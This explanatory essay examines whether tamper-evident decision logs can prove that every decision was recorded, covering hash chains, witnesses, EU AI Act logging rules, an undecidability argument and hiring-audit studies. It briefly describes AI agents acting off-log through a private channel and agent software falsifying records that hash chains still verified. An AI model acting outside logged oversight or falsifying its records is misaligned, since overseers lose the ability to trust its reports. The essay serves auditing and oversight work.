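# Proving that a decision log is complete when decisions may be made outside it

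## What decision logs are and who relies on them

A decision log is an organisation's running record of what it decided, when, which person or system decided, and on what authority. Banks keep these logs for loans, and hospitals keep them for treatment orders. Firms that run AI agents (software that uses a language model to take actions such as sending email or moving money) now offer logs as evidence that people still approve what the agents do. Cryptography can make it very hard to change an entry unnoticed, but it does not show that every decision was recorded.

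Suppose a firm tells its regulator that a person approves every consequential action its AI agents take, and hands over a log of 12,000 approvals from the past year as proof. The firm is the *operator*, the organisation whose decisions are being examined and which normally keeps the log. The regulator sends an *auditor*, an outside party that checks the operator's claims about its decisions. But when the firm's sales team is in a hurry, it instructs one of the agents through a private messaging account, and over the year the agent sends 500 contracts this way without approval or a log entry. Sending each contract is an *off-log decision*, meaning a decision within the log's stated scope that has no entry. The messaging account is a *shadow system*, meaning any tool, model, list or communication channel through which people or agents make decisions outside the logged system.

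The log in this example has *integrity*, meaning that nobody has changed, removed or reordered its entries since the operator wrote them. It lacks *completeness*, which requires an entry for every decision within the stated scope. Its *coverage*, the share of in-scope decisions that have an entry, is 12,000 out of 12,500, or 96%. The auditor has only the 12,000 entries and cannot calculate the coverage from them.

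The words "stated scope" matter a good deal, and people can dispute what counts as a consequential action. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, takes a narrower version of the firm's statement, "a person approves every external email", and points out that it names no policy version, period, record or writer of the record. Once Zhao adds these details, the claim becomes that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March met version 3 of a particular policy. This excludes emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover a batch of documents. A reader who accepts a log as proof of the broad statement may have proof only of a much narrower one. Such statements appear in system documentation, procurement answers and incident reports, Zhao notes, so customers and accident investigators rely on them, as do regulators.

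Rival developers and rival states could use decision logs to check whether the other side is keeping an agreement. Two laboratories might agree, for example, to have a person approve every change to the training of their strongest models. Both know that if a reviewer takes a day over a change that an agent could make in an hour, a laboratory that quietly lets the agent go ahead gains most of a day each time. A laboratory that suspects the other of breaking the agreement therefore has a motive to break it too, even if it would much prefer that both kept it. Good evidence about the other side's conduct would weaken that motive, and a decision log is an obvious source of such evidence. But the party that writes the log would gain from leaving things out of it, and a competitor, unlike a regulator, usually has no power to demand other documents or enter the premises.

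### How an append-only log works

The operator of an append-only log can add entries but cannot alter or remove old ones without leaving signs a reader can detect. The basic tool for this is a cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a fixed-length value called a *hash*. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

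A *hash chain* uses these fingerprints to tie each entry to the one before it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, an individual proposal for a logging format for AI agents, gives a typical recipe. The software puts the previous record into a standard form, so that the same content always yields the same bytes, computes its SHA-256 hash and stores that hash in the new record:

prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(record N−1)

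The first record has nothing before it, so its field for the previous record's hash is empty. A reader verifies the log by recomputing every hash and comparing it with the stored one. A mismatch at record N means the chain breaks there.

Take a log with four entries.

| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent asks to pay an invoice; reviewer approves | none |
| 2 | Agent asks to send a contract; reviewer refuses | hash of entry 1 |
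| 3 | Agent asks to issue a refund; reviewer approves | hash of entry 2 |
| 4 | Agent asks to close an account; reviewer approves | hash of entry 3 |

The agent sent the contract anyway, and the operator now changes "refuses" to "approves" in entry 2. The auditor hashes the altered entry and compares the result with the hash in entry 3. They differ, so the check at entry 3 fails, while the checks at entries 2 and 4 still pass. The operator can write the new hash into entry 3, but that changes entry 3, so the check at entry 4 fails instead. If the operator corrects entry 4 as well, every check inside the chain passes again. Digital signatures do not prevent this when the operator holds the signing key, because the operator can sign the altered entries too.

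The only remaining trace of the alteration is that the hash of entry 4 has changed. An auditor who kept a record of the original hash will see the difference. Zhao likewise notes that even when a chain verifies perfectly, an auditor cannot rule out that the operator rewrote all of it unless an independent party holds a checkpoint. The checkpoint also reveals deletions at the end of the log. If the operator deletes entry 4, the first three entries still form an intact chain, and only someone who holds the old final hash can tell that a fourth existed.

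A chain has to be checked entry by entry, which is slow for a log with millions of entries. A *Merkle tree* arranges the hashes so that a reader can check a single entry with very little data, and the entries need not store one another's hashes. If H is the hash function and A, B, C and D are the hashes of entries 1 to 4, the software computes AB = H(A, B) and CD = H(C, D), then hashes those two results together to get a single *root*, H(AB, CD). The root depends on every entry and on their order.

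An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the log with a given root. For entry 2, the operator supplies A and CD. The auditor hashes entry 2 to get B, combines A and B to get AB, combines AB and CD, and compares the result with the root already on file. If entry 2 has been changed from "refuses" to "approves", B and every hash above it change too, so the result doesn't match the root on file. The number of hashes in the proof grows with the number of levels in the tree, and is about 20 for a log of a million entries.

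A *consistency proof* shows that a later version of the log extends an earlier one. Suppose the log held only entries 1 and 2 yesterday, and the auditor kept its root, AB. Today the log holds four entries and has a new root. The operator supplies CD, and the auditor checks that H(AB, CD) equals the new root. If it does, today's log begins with the same two entries in the same order. If the operator had altered entry 2 overnight, it would have built today's root from a different value in place of AB, and it could not find any CD that makes H(AB, CD) equal that root.

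The operator can still keep two logs. It might show the regulator a version in which the reviewer refused the contract and the customer one in which the reviewer approved it. Each version has its own root, and every proof within it succeeds. The usual defence is to enlist *witnesses*, outside parties that remember the last root they signed, demand a consistency proof for each new one, and sign only if the proof succeeds. Readers then refuse any root that lacks enough signatures from an agreed list of witnesses. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, any two sets of signers share at least one member, so the operator could get two conflicting logs accepted only if at least one witness broke the rules and signed both. A threshold of four raises that minimum to three dishonest witnesses, but fewer offline witnesses are then enough to delay the log.

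Witnesses need to see only hashes, so an operator can use them without disclosing its decisions to competitors. But witnesses cannot tell from hashes whether an entry is true or whether a decision was left out of the log.

### Occurrence and completeness

Financial auditors have long distinguished two properties of records. International Standard on Auditing 315, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board revised in 2019, calls them *occurrence*, meaning that the recorded events happened, and *completeness*, meaning that every event that should have been recorded was. A company that wants to look more profitable than it is might invent sales, which is a failure of occurrence, or leave a debt off its books, which is a failure of completeness.

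Auditors test occurrence and completeness in opposite directions. To test occurrence, they start from a log entry and look for outside evidence that it is true. In Zhao's teaching case, an agent emails documents, and its log contains an email with an approval attached. The firm's authorisation server, which issues permissions, has a record that a user approved that recipient and attachment at 10:02:11. The mail gateway, through which external email must pass, has a record of delivery at 10:02:15 with the same recipient and attachment. The three records were written separately and agree, which is good evidence that this email went out with approval.

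To test completeness, an auditor has to start with evidence from outside the records being tested, such as a supplier's confirmation or a bank statement, and trace each event back into them. In Zhao's case, the gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. The log's signatures and hash chain all verify, and nothing in the log would have led anyone to the fourth email.

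The direction affects how much assurance an ordinary spot check can give. Suppose the auditor in the opening example draws 200 of the 12,000 approvals at random, interviews the reviewers and finds that all 200 are genuine. That is strong evidence that false approvals are rare. It is not direct evidence about the 500 contracts, because a sample drawn from the log cannot include them. An operator that passes such a check has shown occurrence, but may be tempted to present the result as proof of completeness too.

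### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires logging for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as biometric identification, education and migration management. Selecting job applicants is also on the list, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) discusses this use at length. Certain AI systems in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, are high-risk too. An agent that ranks job applicants would therefore be subject to the logging requirement, while one that only emails contracts to customers probably would not.

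Three provisions bear on logs:

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The events are those relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system once it is on the market, and to monitoring its operation.
- Article 19 requires providers, the organisations that develop a system and put it on the market or into service, to keep the automatically generated logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and generally for at least six months.
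- Article 26(6) places a matching duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system.

Articles 19 and 26(6) cover only the logs that the provider or deployer controls. The firm in the example would be a deployer, and also a provider if it had built the agents and put them into service under its own name.

Most of Article 12 concerns events in a system's operation, not decisions by people. Its special rule for remote biometric identification comes closest to requiring a log of approvals, because the log must identify the people who verified the results. For other high-risk uses, the Article does not expressly require an entry each time a person approves or overrides something.

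The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. For AI systems in products covered by Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028. (Older documents, including Sharif's March 2026 proposal, give August 2026.) The recitals attribute the delay to technical standards being prepared late and national bodies and procedures being set up slowly. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their designs change significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Regulators may therefore encounter high-risk systems that the logging duty does not cover for some years.

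Even when Article 12 applies, it does not solve the problem of proving that a log is complete. Zhao observes that it requires recording but does not specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. An operator could comply by keeping a log that its own software writes and that nobody else can check against anything else. The Article does not require an independent record in which an auditor might find the 500 contracts.

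Two technical standards on logging are in preparation and could fill the gap. The international one is ISO/IEC 24970. National bodies voted on its earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026, and Zhao reports that the final draft reached stage 50.20, the start of the closing vote, on 28 August 2026. The European one, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment in May 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and Zhao found it listed as "Under Approval" on 29 September. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international standard supplies the technical foundation, and the European one refers to it and maps it onto the Act, so a firm that follows the finished standard can be legally presumed to comply with the Act. The standard whose reference the European Commission announced in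 October 2026 covers quality management, not logging. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard of its kind.

The May draft of prEN 18229-1 has sections on how to identify the events to log, how to reassess that choice over time, how long to store logs and how to protect them. No section heading mentions a record kept by another party. A working-group draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, goes further on integrity by requiring implementers to keep tamper-evident audit records. Zhao compared current drafts related to logging from several bodies and found that they specify what a system should record or make possible, but not which records would settle a particular claim.

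## Why an unaltered log can still be incomplete

Suppose the regulator recomputes every hash in the firm's log of 12,000 approvals, compares the last one with a checkpoint held by an independent party, and finds no alteration. The regulator still cannot conclude that a person approved every consequential action. Zhao proves this by considering two possible histories of the same period, and the proof holds however carefully anyone reads the log.

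### Two histories with the same log

Zhao assumes that the audited party (the AI agents and the team that runs them) writes its own records and can leave actions out of them, but never records one that did not happen. Other parties, such as a separate team that runs the mail gateway, also keep records. Their records are accurate about whatever passes through the gateway, and the audited party cannot alter or forge them.

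These assumptions are generous to the operator, since a real one might invent entries as well as omit them. If a log cannot prove completeness when its writer never invents entries, it also cannot do so when the writer might.

Records can also go missing by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a log silently lost 9.66% of its records when two writers used it at once, and 31.32% with eight. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found unintended gaps in agents' records that appeared complete.

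Two different histories of the firm's year would produce the same log. In history A, the agents took 12,000 consequential actions, a person approved each one, and the log has 12,000 entries. In history B, the agents took the same 12,000 actions and also sent the 500 unapproved contracts, which the firm left out of the log. An auditor who reads only the log can't tell which history happened.

The auditor applies some rule that turns data into a verdict. Zhao calls a rule *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. A sound rule may also return "undecidable". Write R(A) and R(B) for the records that the auditor reads in the two histories, and V for the rule. Then:

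- R(A) = R(B), so V(R(A)) = V(R(B)). The verdict is the same in both histories.
- The claim is true in history A, so the verdict cannot be "contradicted".
- The claim is false in history B, so the verdict cannot be "supported".

The only remaining answer is "undecidable." This is Zhao's lemma, which holds for any rule, including one that a very capable AI system applies to every byte of the log.

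*The Fault Detection Problem* (Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, 2009) uses the same reasoning to work out which faults the honest machines in a network can detect. It constructs two runs of a network in which the honest machines send and receive the same messages, although every machine follows the rules in the first run and some machine breaks them in the second. A fault detector would have to accuse a machine in the second run and none in the first, using identical information. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) states the condition more generally: a record can be used to answer a yes-or-no question only if the answer is determined by what the record contains. The firm's log does not determine whether the firm sent off-log contracts, because the answer differs between histories A and B while the log stays the same.

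One of the three corollaries Zhao draws from the lemma is about coverage, and it concerns any records the auditor also reads that are outside the operator's control. If, in every possible history, the agents could have taken one more action in breach of the policy without changing those records, then a sound rule never returns "supported". When the claim is false, "supported" would be wrong. When the claim is true, the agents could have taken the extra action and the operator could have omitted it from its own log. The claim would then be false with every record unchanged, so the lemma applies.

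This problem remains even when an auditor has more than the operator's log. A regulator might also obtain the mail gateway's complete and accurate delivery record. But if the agents can send contracts through a private messaging account, the gateway's record would be the same whether or not they did, so the regulator still could not support the broad claim that the log includes every decision.

The corollary on integrity is that cryptographic checks cannot detect an omitted action. The operator's signatures, its hash chain and any outside checkpoints of the log all depend on the entries that the operator submits. An omitted action changes none of those entries, so the checks pass whether or not the action happened. Dai and colleagues had an agent's software falsify 28 records as it wrote them, and a hash chain could still verify on all 28 because it depends on the records as submitted.

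Zhao's remaining corollary applies the argument to approvals. If only the operator's own software records that a person clicked "approve", the same records could exist even if nobody clicked it. So a log that only the operator writes does not prove that it has an entry for every action, or that a person gave the approvals it records.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao defines the three verdicts for claims that every action within a stated scope met a stated policy. The teaching case from the previous section illustrates two of them. Its policy requires a person to approve a permission from the authorisation server for each recipient and attachment before the agent sends the email.

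| Verdict | What the auditor needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Evidence that the records cover every action in scope, and that every action met the policy | None in the case; the auditor would have to match every delivery in March to a permission |
| Contradicted | Proof that one authentic action in scope broke the policy | The gateway delivered an email on 6 March, the agent's own log confirms that the agent sent it, and the server's complete record has no permission for it |
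| Undecidable | Neither of the above | The agent's log names no permission for one email, and the firm lost the server's record for that hour in a storage migration |

The email of 6 March was confirmed in the agent's chat interface under a user's account, but the policy required a permission from the authorisation server, so the claim still fails. The auditor can treat the missing permission as a violation only because the server's record is complete for the relevant period. An auditor who uses a missing entry to refute a claim therefore relies on someone else's record being complete.

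A mismatch between two records also may not prove that a log is incomplete. Zhao classes the email that appears in the gateway's record but not in the agent's log as undecidable, because the agent shares its account with people and one of them may have sent it. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov illustrate the same difficulty with two machines that each send a number from 1 to 10 to a third, which adds them and passes on the total. A machine that receives a total of 23 can detect that at least one of the three broke the rules, but it cannot identify which.

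When the verdict is "undecidable", Zhao asks the auditor to name the record that would have settled it. Sometimes only one field is missing. *Auditable Agents* (2026), an earlier framework from the same research group, describes a log that contains a database call but not the query or the data returned. Such a log can have full coverage and still leave an auditor unable to reconstruct what the agent did. Completeness is therefore necessary, but not always sufficient, for a claim about all of an operator's decisions.

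### Why refuting is easier than supporting

A single authentic contract without approval is enough to refute the claim that a person approves every consequential action, however many others there were. To support the claim, the auditor needs independent records that would have looked different if any violation had occurred, including violations by routes nobody has thought of. Zhao adds that such records are necessary but not sufficient. Full support would also require something such as a gateway that no action can bypass.

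Distributed systems theory has a similar asymmetry. Schlögl and Schmid (2023), in *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, describe earlier work on networks in which machines may misbehave in any way and messages may take any length of time to arrive. A machine in such a network can sometimes establish that another is faulty, but it can never reliably establish that another is working correctly.

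Omissions are hard to prove even when somebody is expecting the missing item. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov point out that if a machine fails to send a required message, the others have no self-contained proof of the failure, because the message may still arrive. Detecting omissions also takes more messages. With up to *f* faulty machines, the correct ones may have to send 3*f* + 4 messages for each message in the original system, compared with *f* + 2 to detect machines that send something they shouldn't. An auditor of decisions usually has a harder task than those machines, because an auditor who has never heard of a contract doesn't know to look for its log entry.

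An honest firm cannot use its log to prove that it recorded every decision, but the log can still help others catch a firm that falsely claims it did. Once the firm has handed over a sealed log and stated that it covers every contract, a customer can refute that statement by producing an authentic contract with no entry. Without the log, the firm could reply that it had recorded the approval somewhere else.

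### Numbered entries and outside timestamps

Numbering the entries lets an auditor detect deletions, but not decisions that were never logged. If the firm deletes entry 7,310, the auditor will find that entry 7,311 follows entry 7,309. But the firm's software assigns a number only when it writes an entry, so the 500 contracts never had numbers and the sequence runs from 1 to 12,000 without a gap.

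Numbering is more effective when a component outside the operator's control assigns the numbers as actions pass through it. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose a design for recording AI agents' actions that includes such a component. They note that an action taken through an unobserved channel still leaves no gap in the numbering.

Another proposal is to have an outside party timestamp the log as it grows. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that publishes a hash of each batch of log entries on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that the operator cannot rewrite. In tests that tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork (a second, conflicting version of the log). A hash chain alone missed changes to the final entry and all forks. With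 100 entries per batch, publishing the hashes for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee blockchain.

Outside timestamps limit how long an operator has to alter the log undetected. Without them, an operator can wait a year, see which decisions turned out badly, and then remove them and rebuild the chain. It can also add a backdated approval. If the system publishes a hash every 100 entries and the agents generate one entry per second, the operator has less than two minutes to decide what the log will contain, so it must choose what to omit before it knows which decisions will embarrass it.

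An operator can keep an action out of the log by routing it around the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals. The system doesn't record actions that bypass it, and its log doesn't show when someone has suppressed an event within a batch. An operator can also delay publication to gain time, which only somebody watching the schedule would notice. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes another sealed record for agents, limits its guarantee in a similar way. The seal covers what the recorder observed crossing the system's boundary, and readers still have to trust the path by which events reach the recorder.

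### What a long clean record adds

Zhao's lemma concerns verdicts that are never wrong, but regulators usually act on probabilities. Ten years of clean logs make a shadow system less likely only if an operator with a shadow system would have been less likely to produce those logs than an operator without one.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, use Bayes' rule to work out how far to trust an AI-written document after a reviewer has checked a few of its claims and found no error. Their formula applies to operators as well:

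P(no shadow system, given a pass) = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Here p is the probability, before the check, that the operator has no shadow system, and q is the probability that an operator with a shadow system would pass the check. The formula assumes that an operator without one always passes.

Suppose the regulator starts with a 20% probability that the firm has a shadow system, so p = 0.8. The firm then produces a clean log. If a shadow system leaves no trace in the log, a firm that has one would produce an equally clean log, so q = 1. The formula gives 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8, so the probability of a shadow system is still 20%. Each further clean year also has q = 1, so the probability remains 20% even after ten years.

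Suppose the regulator runs an outside test, such as a search of the firm's payment records, that would find a shadow system 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The test finds nothing. A firm with a shadow system had a 40% chance of this result, so q = 0.4, and the formula gives a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.08), or about 91%, that the firm has no shadow system. The probability that it has one has fallen from 20% to about 9%.

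Among 1,000 such firms, 200 have shadow systems. All 1,000 produce clean logs, so the logs don't distinguish those 200 from the rest. The outside test catches 120 of the 200. Of the 880 firms where it finds nothing, 80 have shadow systems, or about 9%.

A second, equally good test, independent of the first, would find 48 of those 80, leaving 32 among 832 firms, or just under 4%. But if the second test is another search of the same payment records, it may miss the same 80 firms, which would leave the probability at 9%.

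The assumption of no false alarms has the same role as Zhao's requirement that an exception be authentic. If it holds, a positive result proves that a shadow system exists. If the test also raised an alarm at 10% of the firms without shadow systems, it would flag 80 of those 800 firms along with the 120 it correctly flags, and an alarm would mean a 60% probability of a shadow system. After a clean result, the probability would be 10%, hardly different from what it would be without false alarms. False alarms therefore weaken the auditor's evidence that a log is incomplete much more than they weaken the reassurance from a clean result.

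The same formula gives the effect of a spot check of the log. Suppose the 20% probability concerned false approvals *inside* the log, and that a dishonest firm would have 120 of them among its 12,000 entries. A random sample of 200 entries would miss them all about 13% of the time, so q = 0.13 and a clean sample cuts the probability from 20% to about 3%. For contracts outside the log, q = 1 and the probability stays at 20%, even if the auditor checks all 12,000 entries.

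A log sometimes contains some evidence that decisions are missing from it. If approvals stop during the busiest week of the year, one explanation is that decisions were being made in a shadow system. But the auditor needs another source to know that the week was busy.

A log that shows no mistakes can be evidence that an operator is making decisions outside it. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 firms have shadow systems where they handle awkward cases, and that 80% of them, or 160, have spotless logs. Of the other 800 firms, suppose that only half, or 400, have spotless logs, because people make mistakes and honest logs record them. A spotless log would then raise the probability that a firm has a shadow system from 20% to about 29%. These figures are invented and aren't evidence of how real operators behave, but they show that a regulator needs some idea of what dishonest operators' logs look like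 before it can treat a spotless log as reassuring.

### The risk of being exposed

The remaining objection is that a careful operator might decide that omitting decisions isn't worth the risk. A customer, an employee or a leaked document could expose the omission, and the operator could not then add the missing entries to the sealed log on file.

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) lists deterrence among the benefits of a system in which networked machines keep tamper-evident logs and check one another's. In the example, a strong fear of exposure might justify starting at a probability of 10% instead of 20%. Reading the clean log would then leave the probability at 10%, because the log gives no further reason to trust the operator.

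Deterrence also depends on someone being able to expose the violation. PeerReview can detect a fault only if it affects a machine that follows the rules. If a machine sends an incriminating message only to a colluding machine that does not report it, the others cannot expose the sender. Haeberlen and colleagues reply that such a fault matters little in practice because the colluding machines appear to the rest of the system to behave correctly. That is reasonable for the file storage and email systems they tested. It is less convincing for human approval, where an unapproved contract can look identical to an approved one and the rule exists to control how the firm makes the decision.

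When outsiders can see the results of off-log decisions, a lack of reports from them is evidence that no such decisions were made, and it is stronger evidence against many decisions than against a few. Suppose each off-log contract has a 1% chance of coming to light within a year, independently of the others. If there were 500 contracts, the chance that at least one would come to light is over 99%, so a year in which none did would cut an initial 20% probability that they exist to less than 0.2%. With five contracts, the chance is only about 5%, and a year without a discovery would leave the probability at roughly 19%. A laboratory that skipped approval for five changes to the training of its strongest model might be even less likely to be exposed, because no customer would receive a copy of anything.

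## Which decisions a log must contain

An operator can also reach 100% coverage without hiding anything, by narrowing what counts as a decision. Suppose all 500 of the firm's unapproved contracts were worth less than $10,000, and the firm announces that only contracts above that value are consequential. The 500 contracts then fall outside the stated scope, so coverage rises from 96% to 100% without anyone adding an entry.

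A customer who produces one of those contracts can no longer refute the firm's claim, because the claim is now true. An operator that narrows the definition of "consequential" can publish an accurate log and leave readers to assume the word has its ordinary meaning, without making the false statements that concealing decisions would require and risking exposure. A coverage figure is meaningless until the scope is fixed, and an operator that may set the scope after the year has ended can define it to include only the decisions it happened to log.

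### Acts, effects and authority

The author of a scope can define decisions by the act of deciding, by the effect produced or by the authority exercised.

A definition by act requires an entry each time a person or system chooses between options. This is closest to what people ordinarily mean by a decision, and it includes choices that are never acted on. It is also the hardest definition to check, because a manager may settle a question on the way to work and click "approve" an hour later, and nobody else has a record of when the choice was made. Messages and minutes preserve some deliberation, but the operator usually holds them. There is also no natural unit to count, since drafting a single contract involves hundreds of choices.

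A definition by effect requires an entry each time a specified effect reaches someone outside the operator, for example when a customer receives a contract or a payment leaves an account. The customer has the contract and the bank has a record of the payment, so an auditor can check the log for both without knowing how the decisions were made. This works less well when the effects stay inside the operator, as when a laboratory changes how it trains its own model.

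A definition by authority requires an entry each time someone uses a reserved power, such as signing contracts or changing the settings of the firm's software. If using the power requires permission from an authorisation server, the server has a record of each permission. The auditor also needs evidence that the authority was valid. Janssen points out that a bare log shows only that somebody used the authority, and that authority is valid only if someone had granted it, nobody had revoked it, and it covered that action at that moment.

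A scope defined by authority has to list the powers that require authority and include every use of them, authorised or not. If it covers only decisions that people make with authority, it leaves out the 500 contracts, because nobody authorised them.

Under any of these definitions, the auditor must also be able to tell which events are in scope. If the scope is "contracts above $10,000" but the records don't include contract values, the auditor can't identify the contracts that the log must contain.

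### Hard cases

Suppose the firm's software automatically pays refunds of up to $50, and a manager raises the limit to $500. Over the next year, the software pays 10,000 refunds that a person would previously have reviewed. A log of effects has an accurate entry for each refund but none for the manager's choice, which let the software pay them all without review. Even if the scope included that choice, a log without it would still have coverage above 99.99% (10,000 of 10,001 decisions), because coverage gives every decision the same weight.

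Omissions like this one are common, according to Piernot in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026). Firms that connect AI services to their own software often log the inputs and outputs, but not the thresholds, configuration or model version that shaped the result. An auditor might infer the date of the manager's change from the payments, since refunds between $50 and $500 start going out without review, but could not tell from them who made the change. A definition by authority includes the change directly if the firm treats changing the limit as a reserved power.

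Decisions not to act leave even less evidence. If an engineer reads a warning about a model and lets its training continue, no customer or bank receives anything. The scope can deal with this by listing occasions that require a decision. For example, every warning would need an entry within a day, even if the entry is "no action", and the auditor could check that each warning has a matching entry. The same method works for complaints and loan applications, where an outsider also knows that the occasion arose. It fails if the engineer notices a problem that never triggered a warning.

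An operator can also divide one large decision into small ones. If contracts of $100,000 or more need approval, a manager can split a $1.08 million purchase into 12 contracts of $90,000, none of which is in scope. A rule that adds together all contracts with the same supplier within a year would bring them back into scope, and the supplier could confirm the total. The manager could still use several suppliers or wait until the next year, so the rule makes splitting less convenient but doesn't prevent it.

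Some decisions happen inside a supplier's system. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs at a firm through a recruitment service, whose software rejects 700 of them before the firm sees their names. The firm logs what it did with the other 300. Its log covers all of its own staff's choices but only 30% of the applicants' outcomes. Piernot describes AI-assisted decisions as chains of models, data sources, business rules and human interventions, often controlled by different organisations, so that the organisation that must explain a decision may not hold the evidence.

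A definition that copes with most of these cases combines effects, powers and occasions. A decision is *consequential* if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It produces a listed effect on someone outside the operator, whether directly or through a supplier.
- It uses a listed power, including the power to change a rule that settles later cases.
- It responds to a listed occasion, such as a safety warning, even if the response is to do nothing.

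Limits on value would apply to the total of related transactions.

This definition does not settle who made the decision. Suppose a reviewer pastes a contract into a private chatbot, which recommends approval, and the reviewer then approves it in the log under their own name. The log has an entry for the contract and for the reviewer's use of authority, so it is complete under this definition. But a regulator that relies on the log to show that people make the decisions would want to know about the chatbot. The customer receives the same contract either way, so only the reviewer and the chatbot's provider are likely to have any trace of the recommendation. The firm could require reviewers to list the tools they consulted. A reviewer who hid the chatbot would then be making a false entry, which is a clearer breach than omitting one but no easier to discover.

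### When a score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) faced a similar question about credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sends the scores to lenders and other businesses. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

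The case was about whether Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, applied to SCHUFA. The Article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. It would not apply if the score was only preparation for the lender's decision.

The CJEU held that the score could be the decision. The regulation does not define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. To establish the score's effect, it relied on the German court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was inadequate. A score therefore counts as a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that this conclusion rests on a factual finding about what lenders do. Whether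 a score is a decision might then depend on which lender SCHUFA sends it to.

The CJEU also worried that a narrower reading would leave a gap. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of the score, because it had made no decision, and the lender generally could not explain it, because it did not have the information. Decision logs could have the same gap, because SCHUFA and the lender could each have a complete log of their own decisions without either log containing the calculation that settled the application.

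An auditor could apply the Article 22 test to the reviewer with the chatbot, even though Article 22 is not a logging rule. If the reviewer almost always follows the chatbot's recommendation, the log's scope should include the recommendation as a decision that needs its own entry. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence, since a careful reviewer would also agree with a chatbot that is usually right. The cases where the chatbot was wrong are more informative, because a careful reviewer would have overruled many of them. But the auditor needs the recommendations to apply the test, and a reviewer who uses a private chatbot has kept them off the log.

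### When operators judge their own scope

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when a rule's scope depends on the operator's own account of how it weighs a score. The law prohibits employers from using certain automated tools in hiring and promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

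The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) defined the tools that count. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool is in scope if the employer does any of the following with its score, ranking or other simplified output:

- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

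Suppose two employers buy the same scoring tool. The first weights the score at 40%, and experience and an interview at 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second weights the score and experience at 30% each and the interview at 40%, so it doesn't need an audit as long as the score never overrules the other factors. A rejected applicant cannot tell the two employers apart, because the audit requirement depends on how the employer makes its decisions, and the evidence of that is inside the employer.

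*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an attempt to measure how many employers obeyed the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with openings in New York. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

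These counts do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that its tool was out of scope. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have chosen not to publish its audit. It might have notified candidates by email or post, or put the documents where the students didn't find them. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot treat a missing report as a violation.

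The 14 reports would mean 70% compliance if 20 of the 267 employers used tools in scope, but only 7% if 200 did. Even the 14 may include employers that did not need an audit, since one employer in the study published a report with a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. However, there is some evidence of real violations. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool in scope and then declined to publish it.

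A longer search, reported in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. After hundreds of hours of work, it had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024. It found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report said more than 98% used applicant tracking software. Some of those companies may not have needed an audit, because such software does not always score candidates in a way that the law covers. The city kept no public collection of the reports, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

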